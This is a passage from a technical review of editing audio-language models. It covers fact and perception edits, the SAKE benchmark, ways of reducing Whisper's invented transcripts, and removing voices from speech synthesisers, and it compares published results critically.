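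In all three parts of the table, editing several layers gave a lower overall score than editing one, by 8 to 17 points, but the comparison is unfair. Chung and colleagues restored the original weights after each single-layer edit but let the multi-layer edits accumulate. They suggest that this accumulation may explain the lower scores. If so, the gap reflects damage from sequential editing, which the protected keys did not prevent. Repeating the multi-layer edits with resets would show how much of the gap comes from accumulation rather than from changing several layers.

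The paper also presents its results as support for choosing layers by tracing. For each choice of key word, it compares the three layers with the strongest tracing effects, listed here from strongest to weakest. With the first word of the subject as the key, layers 29, 28 and 27 of the encoder scored 71.70, 73.34 and 73.34. With the last word, layers 12, 10 and 8 of the language model scored 56.47, 57.63 and 63.88. In both cases, the layer that tracing ranked first scored lowest. Tracing may have found a suitable region, but testing that would require edits at layers where it found little effect. Within the region, its ranking was a poor guide to which layer to edit, much as Hase and colleagues found for text.

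### A new fact or a misheard name

The encoder edits score better, but it isn't clear that they change any fact. The edit adjusts the vectors for "Metropolitan France's" until the language model answers "Lyon". It could do this by making those vectors resemble the ones for the name of the region around Lyon. The language model would then answer correctly about the wrong place, and what it has stored about France would be unchanged.

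Chung and colleagues asked every test question aloud, so their scores can't show which of the two possibilities is correct. A typed question does not pass through the audio encoder, so if only the encoder is edited, the typed answer remains "Paris". Making the correction hold for both spoken and typed questions therefore requires an edit outside the encoder.

For edits to the language model, the typed test is informative. If an edit made with a spoken prompt also changes the typed answer, the two forms of the name lead to the same stored association. If only the spoken answer changes, the edit has caught something specific to the speech route. Further questions would show what an encoder edit has done:

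| Question after the edit | If the fact changed | If the name is misheard |
|---|---|---|
| The capital, asked aloud | Lyon | Lyon |
| The capital, typed | Lyon | Paris |
| "Repeat the name you heard" | Metropolitan France | Another name |
| Another spoken question about France | Same answer as before | Possibly a different answer |

An encoder edit could also leave the name recognisable and add a hint of "Lyon" to it. The first two answers would then match the last column, and the other two would match the middle column. The existing tests don't detect any of this because the reworded prompts ask about the same property and the locality prompts ask about other subjects.

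Two years earlier, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction for images in *MC-MKE*. They separate misrecognition, such as mistaking a photograph of the footballer Alexis Mac Allister for one of Messi, from misreading, such as recognising Messi but naming the wrong club. Suppose a model mistakes a photograph of Messi for one of Mac Allister and so answers "Liverpool" when asked which club he plays for. Teaching it that Mac Allister plays for Inter Miami would correct its answer about the photograph but make it wrong about Mac Allister's club.

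One experiment tested whether a fact edited through a picture also changed when the question named the subject in words. In the model MiniGPT-v2, fine-tuning the connector gave the new answer to 99.0% of the picture questions but only 24.1% of the text questions. Fine-tuning the language model's last layer gave it to 88.5% of the picture questions and 84.3% of the text questions, but locality was 2.0%, so the model had probably learned to give the new answer to almost anything. Editing the connector worked better when the aim was to change which object the model recognised and have its answers to follow-up questions change to match, though at most 38% of those answers did. *SAKE* covers the audio counterpart, where the aim is to change how the model recognises a sound.

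Other evidence suggests that Qwen2-Audio's encoder mostly supplies words. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, trained simple classifiers to read characters from the model's internal states. The classifiers recovered about half the characters of the spoken sentence at the language model's first layer, compared with 3% in another model, Ultravox. Billa concludes that the encoder acts much like a speech recogniser.

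Billa also removed the directions that predict text from nine layers at once. Accuracy fell to zero on all five tasks, while removing random directions did much less harm. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the tasks was a two-way choice between positive and negative, where guessing would score about 50%. A score of zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers, perhaps because it also needs those directions to generate text.

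### When the correction is typed and the question is spoken

In practice, engineers are more likely to correct a model with text and then let people talk to it. To test this, *Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-Omni on 14,267 typed questions and answers, then asked it the same questions in text and in speech. The model gave the exact answer to 91.9% of the typed questions and 15.2% of the spoken ones.

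The facts were evidently in the model, so the failure was in retrieving them from spoken questions. Hsu and colleagues partly repaired this without changing the weights, by adding a vector to the model's state at the last position of the prompt. Using the same vector for every question raised the share of exact answers from 15.0% to 29.9% on questions they had not used to fit the repair. Adding a correction tailored to each question raised it to 31.4%. The shared vector can't contain the individual answers, so it must make stored ones easier to retrieve.

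However, the gap may overstate the difference between speech and text. The typed questions used the same plain format as the training data, while the spoken ones used the model's usual audio format. After ten rounds of training on one format, a model might do worse on any other, even in writing. Testing typed questions in the chat format would separate the effect of format from the effect of speech. The update was also far broader than an edit to one layer, so we can't use these figures to predict how often a local edit would fail.

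If a rank-one edit to the language model takes $k_*$ from the typed name, and $k$ comes from the spoken one, the correction applies to the spoken question at that layer only if the factor $\alpha(k)$ is close to 1. An engineer can check this directly.

Low values seem likely in Qwen2-Audio, because Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, found only weak similarity between that model's internal states for typed and spoken versions of the same questions. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the states for the two versions were similar in the middle layers, but the models' preferences among the possible answers still diverged in the late layers. A high $\alpha$ therefore doesn't guarantee the right spoken answer. Even without an edit, all four models in the study scored lower on spoken questions than on written ones. On one set of reasoning tasks,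 Qwen2.5-Omni got 72.7% right in writing and 59.9% in speech. A test of an edit therefore has to compare scores before and after the edit separately for written and spoken questions.

If only the words of the question matter, the engineer can avoid the problem by transcribing the speech and giving the text to the edited language model. Billa found that such pipelines matched or exceeded the open audio-language models on topic, sentiment and common-sense questions, and were more robust to background noise. In a pipeline, though, the correction depends on the speech recogniser spelling the name correctly.

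## Editing how a model hears voices, emotions and animal sounds

Transcribing a recording helps only when the question is about its words. In *SAKURA*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) gave a language model only the transcript and asked which animal was making a sound. It chose correctly in 30.8% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. An engineer has to change how a model processes the sound itself to correct what it hears in a croak or an angry voice.

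### Categories and facts

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* dealt with facts such as France's capital, where the question names the subject and the edit changes the answer. A frog's croak doesn't name a subject, and the label "frog" covers an unlimited number of recordings, which differ in species, distance, background noise and microphone. The model has to distinguish each new one from the sounds of other animals. Editing the label therefore means moving the boundary between frogs and other animals, and a single example recording doesn't show how far to move it.

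Suppose a model scores every animal for each recording and names the one with the highest score. A frog recording scores 6 for frog, 2 for hen and 1 for dog. A hen recording scores 5 for hen, 2 for frog and 1 for dog. Adding 6 points to the dog score every time makes the model label the frog recording "dog", by 7 to 6, but it also makes the model label the hen recording "dog", by 7 to 5. Adding the frog score to the dog score instead gives the frog recording 7 for dog and the hen recording only 3, so the model still labels the hen recording "hen". Testing the two edits only on frog recordings would not reveal this difference.

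### A benchmark for edits to perception

Researchers at National Taiwan University and NVIDIA first posted *SAKE* in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026. It tests edits to four attributes of sound: the speaker's sex (two labels), emotion (five), the language spoken (eight) and the animal making the sound (nine). Each of its 1,200 test edits, 300 per attribute, has a recording, a multiple-choice question and a new label. Most of the recordings come from *SAKURA* and last about five seconds.

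In one edit, the recording is a frog and the new label is "dog". If $a$ is a recording and $x$ asks which animal it contains, the ideal edited model is

$$f'(a, x) = \begin{cases} \text{dog} & \text{if } a \text{ contains a frog,} \\ f(a, x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The benchmark checks this with several kinds of generality and locality:

| Score | What the model receives | Intended answer |
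|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The same croak and question | Dog |
| Generality | The same croak, with the question reworded | Dog |
| Generality | Another frog, with or without rewording | Dog |
| Locality | A question about another attribute, such as emotion | As before |
| Locality | Another animal, such as a hen | As before |
| Locality | A real dog | As before |
| Locality | Unrelated audio tasks, or typed questions without audio | As before |
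| Portability | The croak, with a question about the animal's diet | Omnivore instead of insectivore |

For portability, the researchers left out answers that suit both labels. "Tail", for instance, would not test an edit from dog to cat.

The edited models write their own answers, which GPT-5 mini then judges. This test is stricter than teacher forcing, which is common in older work on text. The judge agreed with people on 98.1% of 420 sampled answers, so its errors are small compared with most of the differences between methods. Each question includes a list of options, which makes it easier than naming a sound unaided.

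The false target labels are a bigger limitation, because a frog-to-dog edit merges two categories that the model was right to separate. If a model mistook some frogs for hens, correcting it would move the boundary between the categories to the right place, and the new answer would match the sound. That may be easier, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the same methods would correct real mistakes. The old labels also come from the dataset, not from the model's own answers. Qwen2-Audio recognised only 64.2% of the emotions in *SAKURA*, so some edits probably replace an answer the model would not have given.

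### The right word without the right sound

The researchers applied eight methods to DeSTA2.5-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. Two methods fine-tune a small part of the model, either the language model's last layer or the modality connector. KE and MEND are learned editors, and WISE uses a side memory. UnKE searches for a new output for one layer and then trains the layer to produce it. The other two are versions of IKE, which puts the edit in the prompt. One version uses only a written instruction, and the other adds example recordings.

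With each of the six methods that change or add weights, every model gave the new label for the edited recording at least 95% of the time. The methods' other scores varied far more. Each cell lists the percentages for DeSTA, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo, in that order.

| Method | New recordings | Other labels of the attribute | Text locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 99 / 100 / 94 | 16 / 10 / 70 | 83 / 76 / 97 | 19 / 24 / 32 |
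| Connector | 85 / 77 / 74 | 48 / 80 / 79 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 55 / 50 / 50 |
| KE | 99 / 88 / 99 | 44 / 61 / 56 | 93 / 86 / 96 | 17 / 27 / 32 |
| MEND | 95 / 96 / 92 | 17 / 49 / 79 | 92 / 87 / 99 | 18 / 26 / 32 |
| UnKE | 93 / 99 / 99 | 11 / 12 / 31 | 89 / 73 / 81 | 17 / 27 / 32 |
| WISE | 100 / 99 / 84 | 4 / 6 / 85 | 83 / 82 / 96 | 17 / 28 / 31 |
| Instruction | 59 / 6 / 10 | 51 / 90 / 88 | 62 / 56 / 81 | 71 / 29 / 37 |
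| Instruction and examples | 39 / 6 / 58 | 50 / 87 / 19 | 57 / 51 / 77 | 34 / 28 / 41 |

In the animal edits on Qwen2-Audio, fine-tuning the last layer made the model give the new label to every new recording of the edited animal. But the model kept its old answer for only 8% of the animals that the edit did not concern. It had probably learned to give the new label, such as "dog", in answer to almost any question about an animal. Testing only on new recordings of the edited animal would not reveal this problem.

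Portability was no better than guessing for most methods. *SAKE* gives the score for guessing as 27.5%. That is correct for its ten-edit sequences if one edit in ten concerns the speaker's sex, which has two options instead of four. In the main test, a quarter of the edits concern the speaker's sex, so guessing should score about 31%.

On DeSTA, most methods did clearly worse than that. After last-layer edits to the speaker's sex, DeSTA answered only 6% of the follow-on questions correctly, where random guessing would get half. When the edit changed "male" to "female", the model learned to call the voice female but nearly always still chose "Mr" as the speaker's title, because it went on reasoning from the old sex.

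### Tuning only the connector

The engineer edits the connector by fine-tuning it on the croak and the question, with "dog" as the answer, while keeping every other weight fixed. *SAKE* allows at most 15 steps per edit. The language model then receives different vectors for the croak and uses these vectors to answer every question about the recording. On DeSTA, editing the connector raised the share of correct titles from 7% to 93%.

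Typed questions without audio never pass through the connector, so editing it can't change their answers, and text locality is always 100%. This was a drawback for spoken facts, because the typed answer stayed wrong. It is useful when editing how the model hears sounds, since what the model knows about frogs and dogs should not change.

In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) found a likely reason why connector edits reach the follow-on questions. They used prompts ending in phrases such as "The speaker's emotion is" and blocked the last token's access to the audio, leaving the model with only the information it had already gathered at the typed words. Accuracy dropped notably in most cases. The model therefore reads much of what it needs from the audio when it answers, and a connector edit changes what it reads. In Qwen2-Audio, the right label emerged on average between layers 24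 and 30 of 32, so an edit to the last layer comes later and may change little more than the word the model outputs.

Image models show the same advantage less consistently. When Zhang and colleagues changed which object MiniGPT-v2 recognised, fine-tuning the connector preserved 66% of unrelated recognitions and fine-tuning the language model preserved 0.6%. In another model, InstructBLIP, both figures were below 1%.

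The connector edit is also narrower. Audio Flamingo always gave the edited recording the new label, but the edit carried over to only 49% of new recordings with the same emotion and 55% of those with the same animal. The result for animals on Qwen2-Audio was closer to the ideal. The model gave the new label to 80% of new recordings, and 94% of its answers about other animals stayed the same.

About half of the follow-on questions still failed. *SAKE* attributes such failures to the edit, on the grounds that the models already have the knowledge and reasoning ability they need. But the unedited Qwen2-Audio, the only one of the three models in *SAKURA*, did no better on follow-on questions about the true labels:

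| Attribute | Unedited model, true label | After a connector edit, new label |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's sex | 47.2% | 62.3% |
| Language | 48.0% | 46.7% |
| Emotion | 39.8% | 42.3% |
| Animal | 61.4% | 48.3% |
| Average | 49.1% | 49.9% |

Qwen2-Audio correctly answered 51.8% of the follow-on questions about sounds it had recognised, and 74.4% when a written caption naming the attribute replaced the recording. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ slightly, but it suggests that much of the failure comes from the model's weak reasoning about sound, which editing a label would not fix.

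Results also depend on the type of question. After connector edits to animals, Qwen2-Audio correctly answered 71% of questions about what a keeper needs, such as a leash, but 37% of those about diet. DeSTA and Audio Flamingo answered 21% and 29% of the diet questions correctly, which is close to guessing. There were only about 38 diet questions, so the differences between models mean little, but a model that now identifies the croak as a dog usually still gets the animal's diet wrong.

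Putting the label into words helps models answer follow-on questions. In *SAKURA*, Qwen2-Audio described each recording, and a text model using that description and a transcript got 74.5% of these questions right. In such a system, replacing one word in the description could be enough to make the frog-to-dog edit. The same effect may explain the highest portability score in the editing benchmark, 71% for DeSTA with a written instruction. The instruction includes both labels and requires the model to apply every property of the new one. With this instruction, however, DeSTA produced the new label for only 64% of the edited recordings and changed 38% of its answers to typed questions. The instruction did little for the other two models.

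### Why the hen changes with the frog

After last-layer edits, 88% to 98% of answers about other attributes stayed the same, compared with 10% to 70% of answers about other labels of the edited attribute. *SAKE* suggests that labels of one attribute overlap, both in how they sound and inside the language model. Sad and fearful speech, for example, can both be slow and low in energy.

The wording of the questions probably matters too. A question about emotion is worded differently from one about animals, so the model can use the text to separate it from a frog-to-dog edit. But a question about a hen can have the same wording as the edited question, so only the sound distinguishes them. Fine-tuning on one frog sound includes no examples of other animals, such as hens, whose labels should stay the same. KE's training does include such examples, and it preserved far more of the answers about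 other animals than last-layer fine-tuning did on DeSTA and Qwen2-Audio, though fewer on Audio Flamingo.

There is some evidence that the labels are separable inside these models. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, counted how often each unit in the language model's MLPs was active for each emotion, then switched off the 0.5% of units most specific to one emotion. With the two best ways of choosing the units, recognition of that emotion fell by 12 to 15 percentage points in three models, including Audio Flamingo 3, while average accuracy on the other emotions changed by no more than two points. An edit confined to such units might leave the neighbouring labels unchanged. But the edit would also have to make the model give a new label, which looks harder, because amplifying the same units raised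 recognition of their emotion by only two to three points.

### Why example recordings don't help

The second version of IKE adds as many as nine worked examples to the instruction, all but one of which include a recording. The examples lowered reliability from 64% to 41% on DeSTA and from 10% to 8% on Qwen2-Audio, although such examples help on text models.

In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave six audio-language models, including these two, one to eight examples of tasks such as recognising emotions. The examples taught the models how to format their answers but did not make the answers more accurate. A single example raised the share of Phi-4-Multimodal's answers in the required format from 60% to 99%.

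To find out how the models used the examples, Piao and colleagues removed all written instructions and gave each recording another recording's label. In the two models they examined, accuracy on emotions stayed about the same. Blocking access to the example labels reduced accuracy on emotion and sex almost to zero. Blocking access to the example recordings reduced it less, except when Qwen2.5-Omni had to identify the speaker's sex. The models mostly used the examples as a list of permitted answers and relied little on the pairing between sound and label, which is what a frog-to-dog edit consists of.

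Audio Flamingo is an exception, since examples raised its reliability from 25% to 59%. But it kept only 35% of its answers about other attributes and 19% of its answers about other labels of the same attribute, so it may just have been repeating labels from the examples.

### Ten edits in a row

The researchers also made ten sequences of ten edits. No label appears twice in a sequence, so the edits never contradict each other. The researchers tested each of the first five edits immediately and again after up to five more edits, so every percentage below is based on 50 cases. The first percentage is reliability right after the edit, and the second is reliability five edits later.

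| Method | DeSTA | Qwen2-Audio | Audio Flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 100 → 54 | 100 → 56 | 100 → 60 |
| Connector | 98 → 46 | 100 → 98 | 100 → 94 |
| KE | 58 → 8 | 72 → 6 | 68 → 10 |
| MEND | 18 → 0 | 88 → 60 | 100 → 94 |
| UnKE | 88 → 20 | 96 → 30 | 98 → 72 |
| WISE | 100 → 62 | 100 → 96 | 100 → 26 |
| Instruction | 58 → 62 | 10 → 10 | 22 → 18 |

MEND scored only 18% on DeSTA even when tested right after an edit, because earlier edits in the same sequence had broken the model. With MEND, 44% of DeSTA's outputs were repetitive nonsense, such as an answer that began with "happy" and then repeated "catholic" over and over. With KE, the share was 48% on DeSTA and about 10% on the other two models. Learned editors also become less suited to text models as edits accumulate.

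Connector tuning rarely produced nonsense, and on two of the three models nearly all its edits persisted. But every sound passes through the connector, so each edit can also affect unrelated recordings. After five edits, audio locality had fallen from 83% to 74% on Qwen2-Audio, from 88% to 76% on Audio Flamingo and from 53% to 40% on DeSTA.

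## Correcting speech recognisers and speech synthesisers

Qwen2-Audio's encoder came from Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. Whisper should transcribe speech and output nothing when nobody is speaking, but it often outputs text anyway. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested it on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background noise of a quiet room. The large-v3 version produced words for 26 clips and at least a full stop for the other 16.

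Much of the invented text is harmless, such as "so" or "thank you for watching", but some is harmful. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they were violent. Whisper invented text more often for speakers who paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do.

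### Where the invented text comes from

Whisper's decoder generates the transcript from the encoder's output one token at a time, much like a small language model. Its self-attention layers process the text written so far, and its cross-attention layers use information from the recording. If the recording contains no speech, the decoder can still produce text that was common in its training data.

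That data consisted of 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, with transcripts that nobody had checked by hand. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that some silence and music probably came with unrelated text, which would teach the model a spurious correlation. Whisper estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech, and the standard software can use this estimate to discard a transcript. But the estimate is often too low for recordings without speech.

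*Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) found that the decoder nevertheless distinguishes speech from other sounds internally. The researchers trained simple classifiers on its states for 400 recordings of speech and 400 of other sounds, focusing on non-speech sounds that Whisper had turned into words. The classifiers for layers 10 to 28 made no errors. However, they used the state at the last token, after Whisper had written its transcript. Invented text such as a lone "so" differs from a sentence in an audiobook, and the classifiers may have partly recognised that difference. The result therefore doesn't show that the decoder had the information when it began to write.

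They traced another fault, in which Whisper repeats a word or phrase over and over, to a more precise location. Using 102 recordings that tended to cause such loops, they replaced the output of one part of the decoder at a time with that part's output for a clean recording. Replacing the cross-attention output in layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, and doing so in layer 18 stopped a further 13%. Replacing the output of a single head in layer 18, one of 640 cross-attention heads in the decoder, reduced repetition by 78.1%. Replacing self-attention or MLP outputs had no measurable effect.

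The encoder contributes to errors too. Glazer and colleagues synthesised 700 sentences containing an unlikely word, such as "white lice" where the context suggested "white rice". Whisper wrote the more likely word in 153. Replacing some of the encoder's activations with those produced by white noise restored the spoken word in 130 of these cases, and doing the same in the decoder restored it in 126. The researchers tried many components, which gave each sentence many chances of a lucky correction. Even so, the result suggests that the encoder is also biased towards words that fit the context, so repairing only the decoder may not be enough.

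### Fine-tuning three heads in each layer

Glazer and colleagues proposed fine-tuning the parts that cause such errors. A few months earlier, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, had done this to reduce the text that the model invents when it hears noise. Each of the 32 decoder layers in large-v3 has 20 self-attention heads, numbered 0 to 19. The researchers switched off the same-numbered head in every layer, one number at a time, and ran the model on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 short clips of city sounds. The unmodified model produced text for 99.97% of the clips. This rate fell for eight of the head numbers, by more than 30 percentage points for head 1, and rose for the other twelve.

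They then fine-tuned only heads 1, 6 and 11 in every layer, using 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts. To check that the model could still transcribe speech, they measured its word error rate on the LibriSpeech audiobooks, which have an easier "clean" test set and a harder "other" one:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{substituted} + \text{deleted} + \text{inserted words}}{\text{words in the correct transcript}}.$$

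| Change to the model | Noise clips with text | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Three heads switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Three heads fine-tuned, 3 passes | 69.79% | 2.16% | 4.08% |
| Three heads fine-tuned, 5 passes | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Whole decoder fine-tuned, 3 passes | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

A model that writes nothing has a word error rate of exactly 100%, so fine-tuning the whole decoder had probably stopped Whisper from writing anything. Training only three heads per layer avoided this. Calm-Whisper is an edit in the strict sense because it permanently changes a chosen part of the weights to correct one behaviour and leaves English transcription almost unchanged.

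The evidence that these particular heads cause the fault is weaker. Each "head" in the experiment is a group of 32 heads that have the same number in different layers. These numbers are arbitrary, so the heads in a group have no special connection to each other. The edit changes three groups, or 96 of the decoder's 640 self-attention heads. Wang and colleagues chose the groups using the same clips they used for the final test, and they did not fine-tune three other groups for comparison. In the earlier experiment on truthfulness in language models, randomly chosen heads often worked as well as the ones researchers had located.

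### Training on noise and on the invented phrases

Audiobooks are also an easy test of whether a model has started to leave out real speech. Zolkepli examined a Malay version of Whisper whose training had included recordings without speech. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips. But when a clip contained a spoken phrase such as "thank you for watching", it transcribed the phrase correctly only 41.1% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the version of Whisper it was based on. Specialising in Malay may explain part of that loss, because the phrases were in 83 languages.

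To separate the effects, Zolkepli collected 40,891 phrases that Whisper is known to invent and had speech synthesisers read out those that researchers had observed at least twice. This produced 22,845 training clips in which the suspicious phrase is the correct transcript. The rest of the training data included noise, music and silence with empty transcripts, and some Malay speech. Zolkepli then fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 ways, each once with the spoken phrases and once without.

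Thirty of the 33 pairs used LoRA, which adds a trainable low-rank change to each selected weight matrix. The change is a sum of 8 to 128 column-times-row products, whereas a rank-one edit uses only one. The other three pairs trained all the weights.

In 31 of the 33 pairs, adding the spoken phrases reduced the share of real recordings without speech for which the model wrote words. It raised the recovery of spoken phrases in 32 pairs. The median changes were −11.8 and +18.6 percentage points. Every run used 16,000 clips, so adding the phrases reduced the number with empty transcripts from about 12,300 to 7,500. Most models still improved on recordings without speech, so training on the phrases seems to have helped them recognise when to write nothing.

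The phrases also added speech in dozens of languages to a mixture whose other speech was mostly Malay, so the comparison doesn't show that the phrases themselves mattered. A third set of runs with the same number of ordinary short sentences would separate the two explanations.

Zolkepli's best model wrote words for one of the 42 silent clips (2.4%), down from 61.9%. The table compares it with a model that had the same settings but no spoken phrases. Zolkepli used 20 recordings in each of 58 languages from FLEURS, a multilingual speech collection. The character error rate is calculated like the word error rate, but with characters instead of words.

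| Measure | Original | Without spoken phrases | With spoken phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings without speech that produced words | 99.9% | 15.0% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 51.1% | 82.7% |
| Word error rate, English audiobooks | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Mean character error rate, FLEURS | 30.5% | 68.0% | 39.8% |

This is one of the two pairs in which the phrases made the model write more over noise. The other model in the pair wrote less over noise but missed half of the spoken phrases. The best model is much better balanced, but it still wrote words for nearly half of the real recordings without speech, so the result on 42 silent clips makes the repair look more complete than it is. The recovery figure may also be too high, because the test phrases came from the same synthesisers as the training phrases.

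All 66 fine-tuned models did worse than the original on FLEURS, with error rates of at least 38.1%, although most were as accurate as the original on English audiobooks. The repair therefore fails the locality criterion for editing, and testing only on English would not have revealed this. It is also closer to ordinary fine-tuning than to an edit, because Zolkepli did not first locate the fault or confine the change to a few layers.

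The results also raise doubts about repairing only the attention layers, as Calm-Whisper does. In runs with the spoken phrases, training the MLPs as well as the attention layers made the model quieter in all 15 matched comparisons, by a median of 13.3 points. A change to both kinds of layer with 14.4 million trainable parameters worked better than a change to attention alone with 62.9 million. But the advantage disappeared without the spoken phrases, which Calm-Whisper didn't use, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

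### How other recognisers can inherit the fault

Developers often train new recognisers on pseudo-labels, which are transcripts generated by an existing model. Distil-Whisper and the Japanese Kotoba-Whisper were trained on Whisper's transcripts. So were NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3, through Granary, a 25-language collection.

The developers of these collections filter out transcripts that look wrong. Zolkepli argues that this removes the evidence of the fault without teaching the new model to avoid it. If Whisper writes "thank you for watching" over music, the filter deletes the clip, whereas a correction would keep it with an empty transcript. Most speech collections also cut out the parts without speech beforehand. Zolkepli found invented text and loops in 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, which contains uncut YouTube audio, but in only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which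 keeps only the speech from podcasts and YouTube.

This explains how the fault could spread, but Zolkepli did not measure the fault in the models trained on pseudo-labels. There is some evidence that such models don't simply inherit it. Canary's developers added audio without speech to its training data, and Distil-Whisper's developers found that it produces less invented text than Whisper on long recordings. Correcting Whisper now won't repair a model that has already inherited the fault, because the two models have separate weights.

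### Corrections while the recogniser runs

Two recent methods steer Whisper without changing its weights. Aparin and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They identified the ten features that best predicted invented text and shifted them in the encoder's last layer.

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) compares the decoder's states for noise that produced text with its states for noise that did not. It identifies the four directions in which the states differ most and removes the components along those directions from the states at layer 28. The software makes this change only if Whisper's estimated probability of no speech is at least 5%.

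| Method | UrbanSound8K clips with text | Word error rate, clean |
|---|---|---|
| Calm-Whisper | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
| Shifting ten encoder features | 95.98% → 30.68% | 2.11% → 2.38% |
| Removing four decoder directions | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% |

All three rows are for the same model and clips. The starting rates differ because Wang and colleagues counted any output, while the other two teams first applied versions of Whisper's no-speech filter. This makes the final rates only roughly comparable.

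The third method has the lowest rate of invented text but discards 2.86% of the clean speech recordings. The second method makes Chinese transcription worse, raising the character error rate on FLEURS from 9.29% to 42.87%. Aparin and colleagues attribute this partly to the autoencoder, which was not trained on Chinese speech.

Putting a separate speech detector in front of Whisper may be the better remedy in many cases. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested one called WhisperX, which left invented text in 5.24% of clips on average across three noise collections, compared with 4.09% for their own method. WhisperX's word error rate on clean audiobooks was 2.67%, less than half that of their method, and it discarded no speech recordings. Detectors vary in accuracy, however, and Wang and colleagues cite only 61% for another detector, Silero, on a collection of environmental sounds.

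### Removing one person's voice by retraining

A zero-shot speech synthesiser can copy a voice from a recording as short as three seconds, even if the speaker was not in its training data. Concept erasure can disconnect an artist's name from a style in an image generator, but this kind of synthesiser has no name to disconnect because the recording specifies the voice.

Leaving the person out of the training data doesn't help either. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, trained the synthesiser VoiceBox from scratch without ten of its speakers, and it still copied their voices. To measure speaker similarity, they used a separate network to turn speech into a vector describing the voice, then took the cosine similarity between the vectors for the generated speech and the recording it should imitate. Excluding the ten speakers lowered this score only from 0.708 to 0.687.

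The method that worked uses the original model as a teacher. VoiceBox speaks in a random voice if it receives a text $y$ but no recording. The researchers train a copy of the model, $\theta^-$, to produce such speech whenever it receives a recording $x_f$ of a person it should no longer imitate:

$$\theta^-(x_f, y) \approx \theta(y).$$

Ordinary training on other speakers continues at the same time. The replacement voice has to vary, because someone could reverse a fixed change such as a higher pitch. In the table, the word error rate measures intelligibility by how accurately a speech recogniser transcribes the generated speech.

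| Method | Removed voices: similarity / word error rate | Other voices: similarity / word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 / 2.1% | 0.649 / 2.1% |
| Training without the speakers | 0.687 / 2.2% | 0.643 / 2.3% |
| Gradient ascent on their recordings | 0.402 / 5.0% | 0.437 / 6.1% |
| Teacher-guided retraining | 0.169 / 2.4% | 0.631 / 2.5% |

A similarity of 0.169 is typical of recordings of two different people. Human listeners' average rating of how closely the generated speech matched a removed voice fell from 4.44 to 1.28. The method also lowered similarity for a person who was not in the original training data, from 0.678 to 0.186.

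Like an edit, teacher-guided retraining is meant to change one behaviour permanently and largely preserve the rest. But it is unlearning by fine-tuning, and Kim and colleagues do not try to find a particular part of the network to change. They also warn that removing one voice could affect people who sound similar. An average over other speakers could hide this damage, just as questions about Messi reveal little about the effects of editing a fact about the prime minister.

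### Suppressing a voice while the synthesiser runs

Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, introduced TruS, which needs no retraining and only one recording of the person. It works on F5-TTS, a synthesiser that starts from noise and turns it into speech over a series of steps. TruS first averages the activations for 30 other speakers. The difference between the person's activation $X$ and this average, scaled to length one, gives a direction $S$ that represents what is distinctive about the voice. During generation, the software changes the activation to

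$$X' = X - 1.2\,(X \cdot S)\,S.$$

If the activation has a component of 5 along $S$, the new component is $5 - 6 = -1$, so the change slightly overshoots zero. TruS applies this change only in layers and at steps where the person's activations differ enough from the average.

Similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten people in the training data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for ten people outside it. The word error rate changed little for people in the training data, from 3.36% to 3.25%, but rose from 2.03% to 3.26% for the others. By the similarity measure, the synthesiser still reproduces much of the voice. Lee and colleagues relied on automatic scores, so it is unclear whether listeners would still recognise the person.

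They also applied teacher-guided retraining to F5-TTS. The retraining took 430 hours on two graphics processors and lowered similarity only to 0.510, while similarity for other voices fell from 0.678 to 0.549. This is far worse than Kim and colleagues' result on VoiceBox, but the two teams used different synthesisers and different networks to measure similarity, so the size and cause of the gap are unclear.

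TruS leaves other voices unchanged only because the software doesn't steer when it receives their recordings. The software therefore has to recognise recordings of people who have opted out, and perfect recognition is assumed in the tests. A company whose software can do this reliably could instead refuse to generate those people's voices. Because TruS steers the synthesiser as it runs and doesn't edit the weights, anyone with a copy of the weights can run the synthesiser without TruS and generate the voices as before.

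## Diagnosing the fault and cleaning the data

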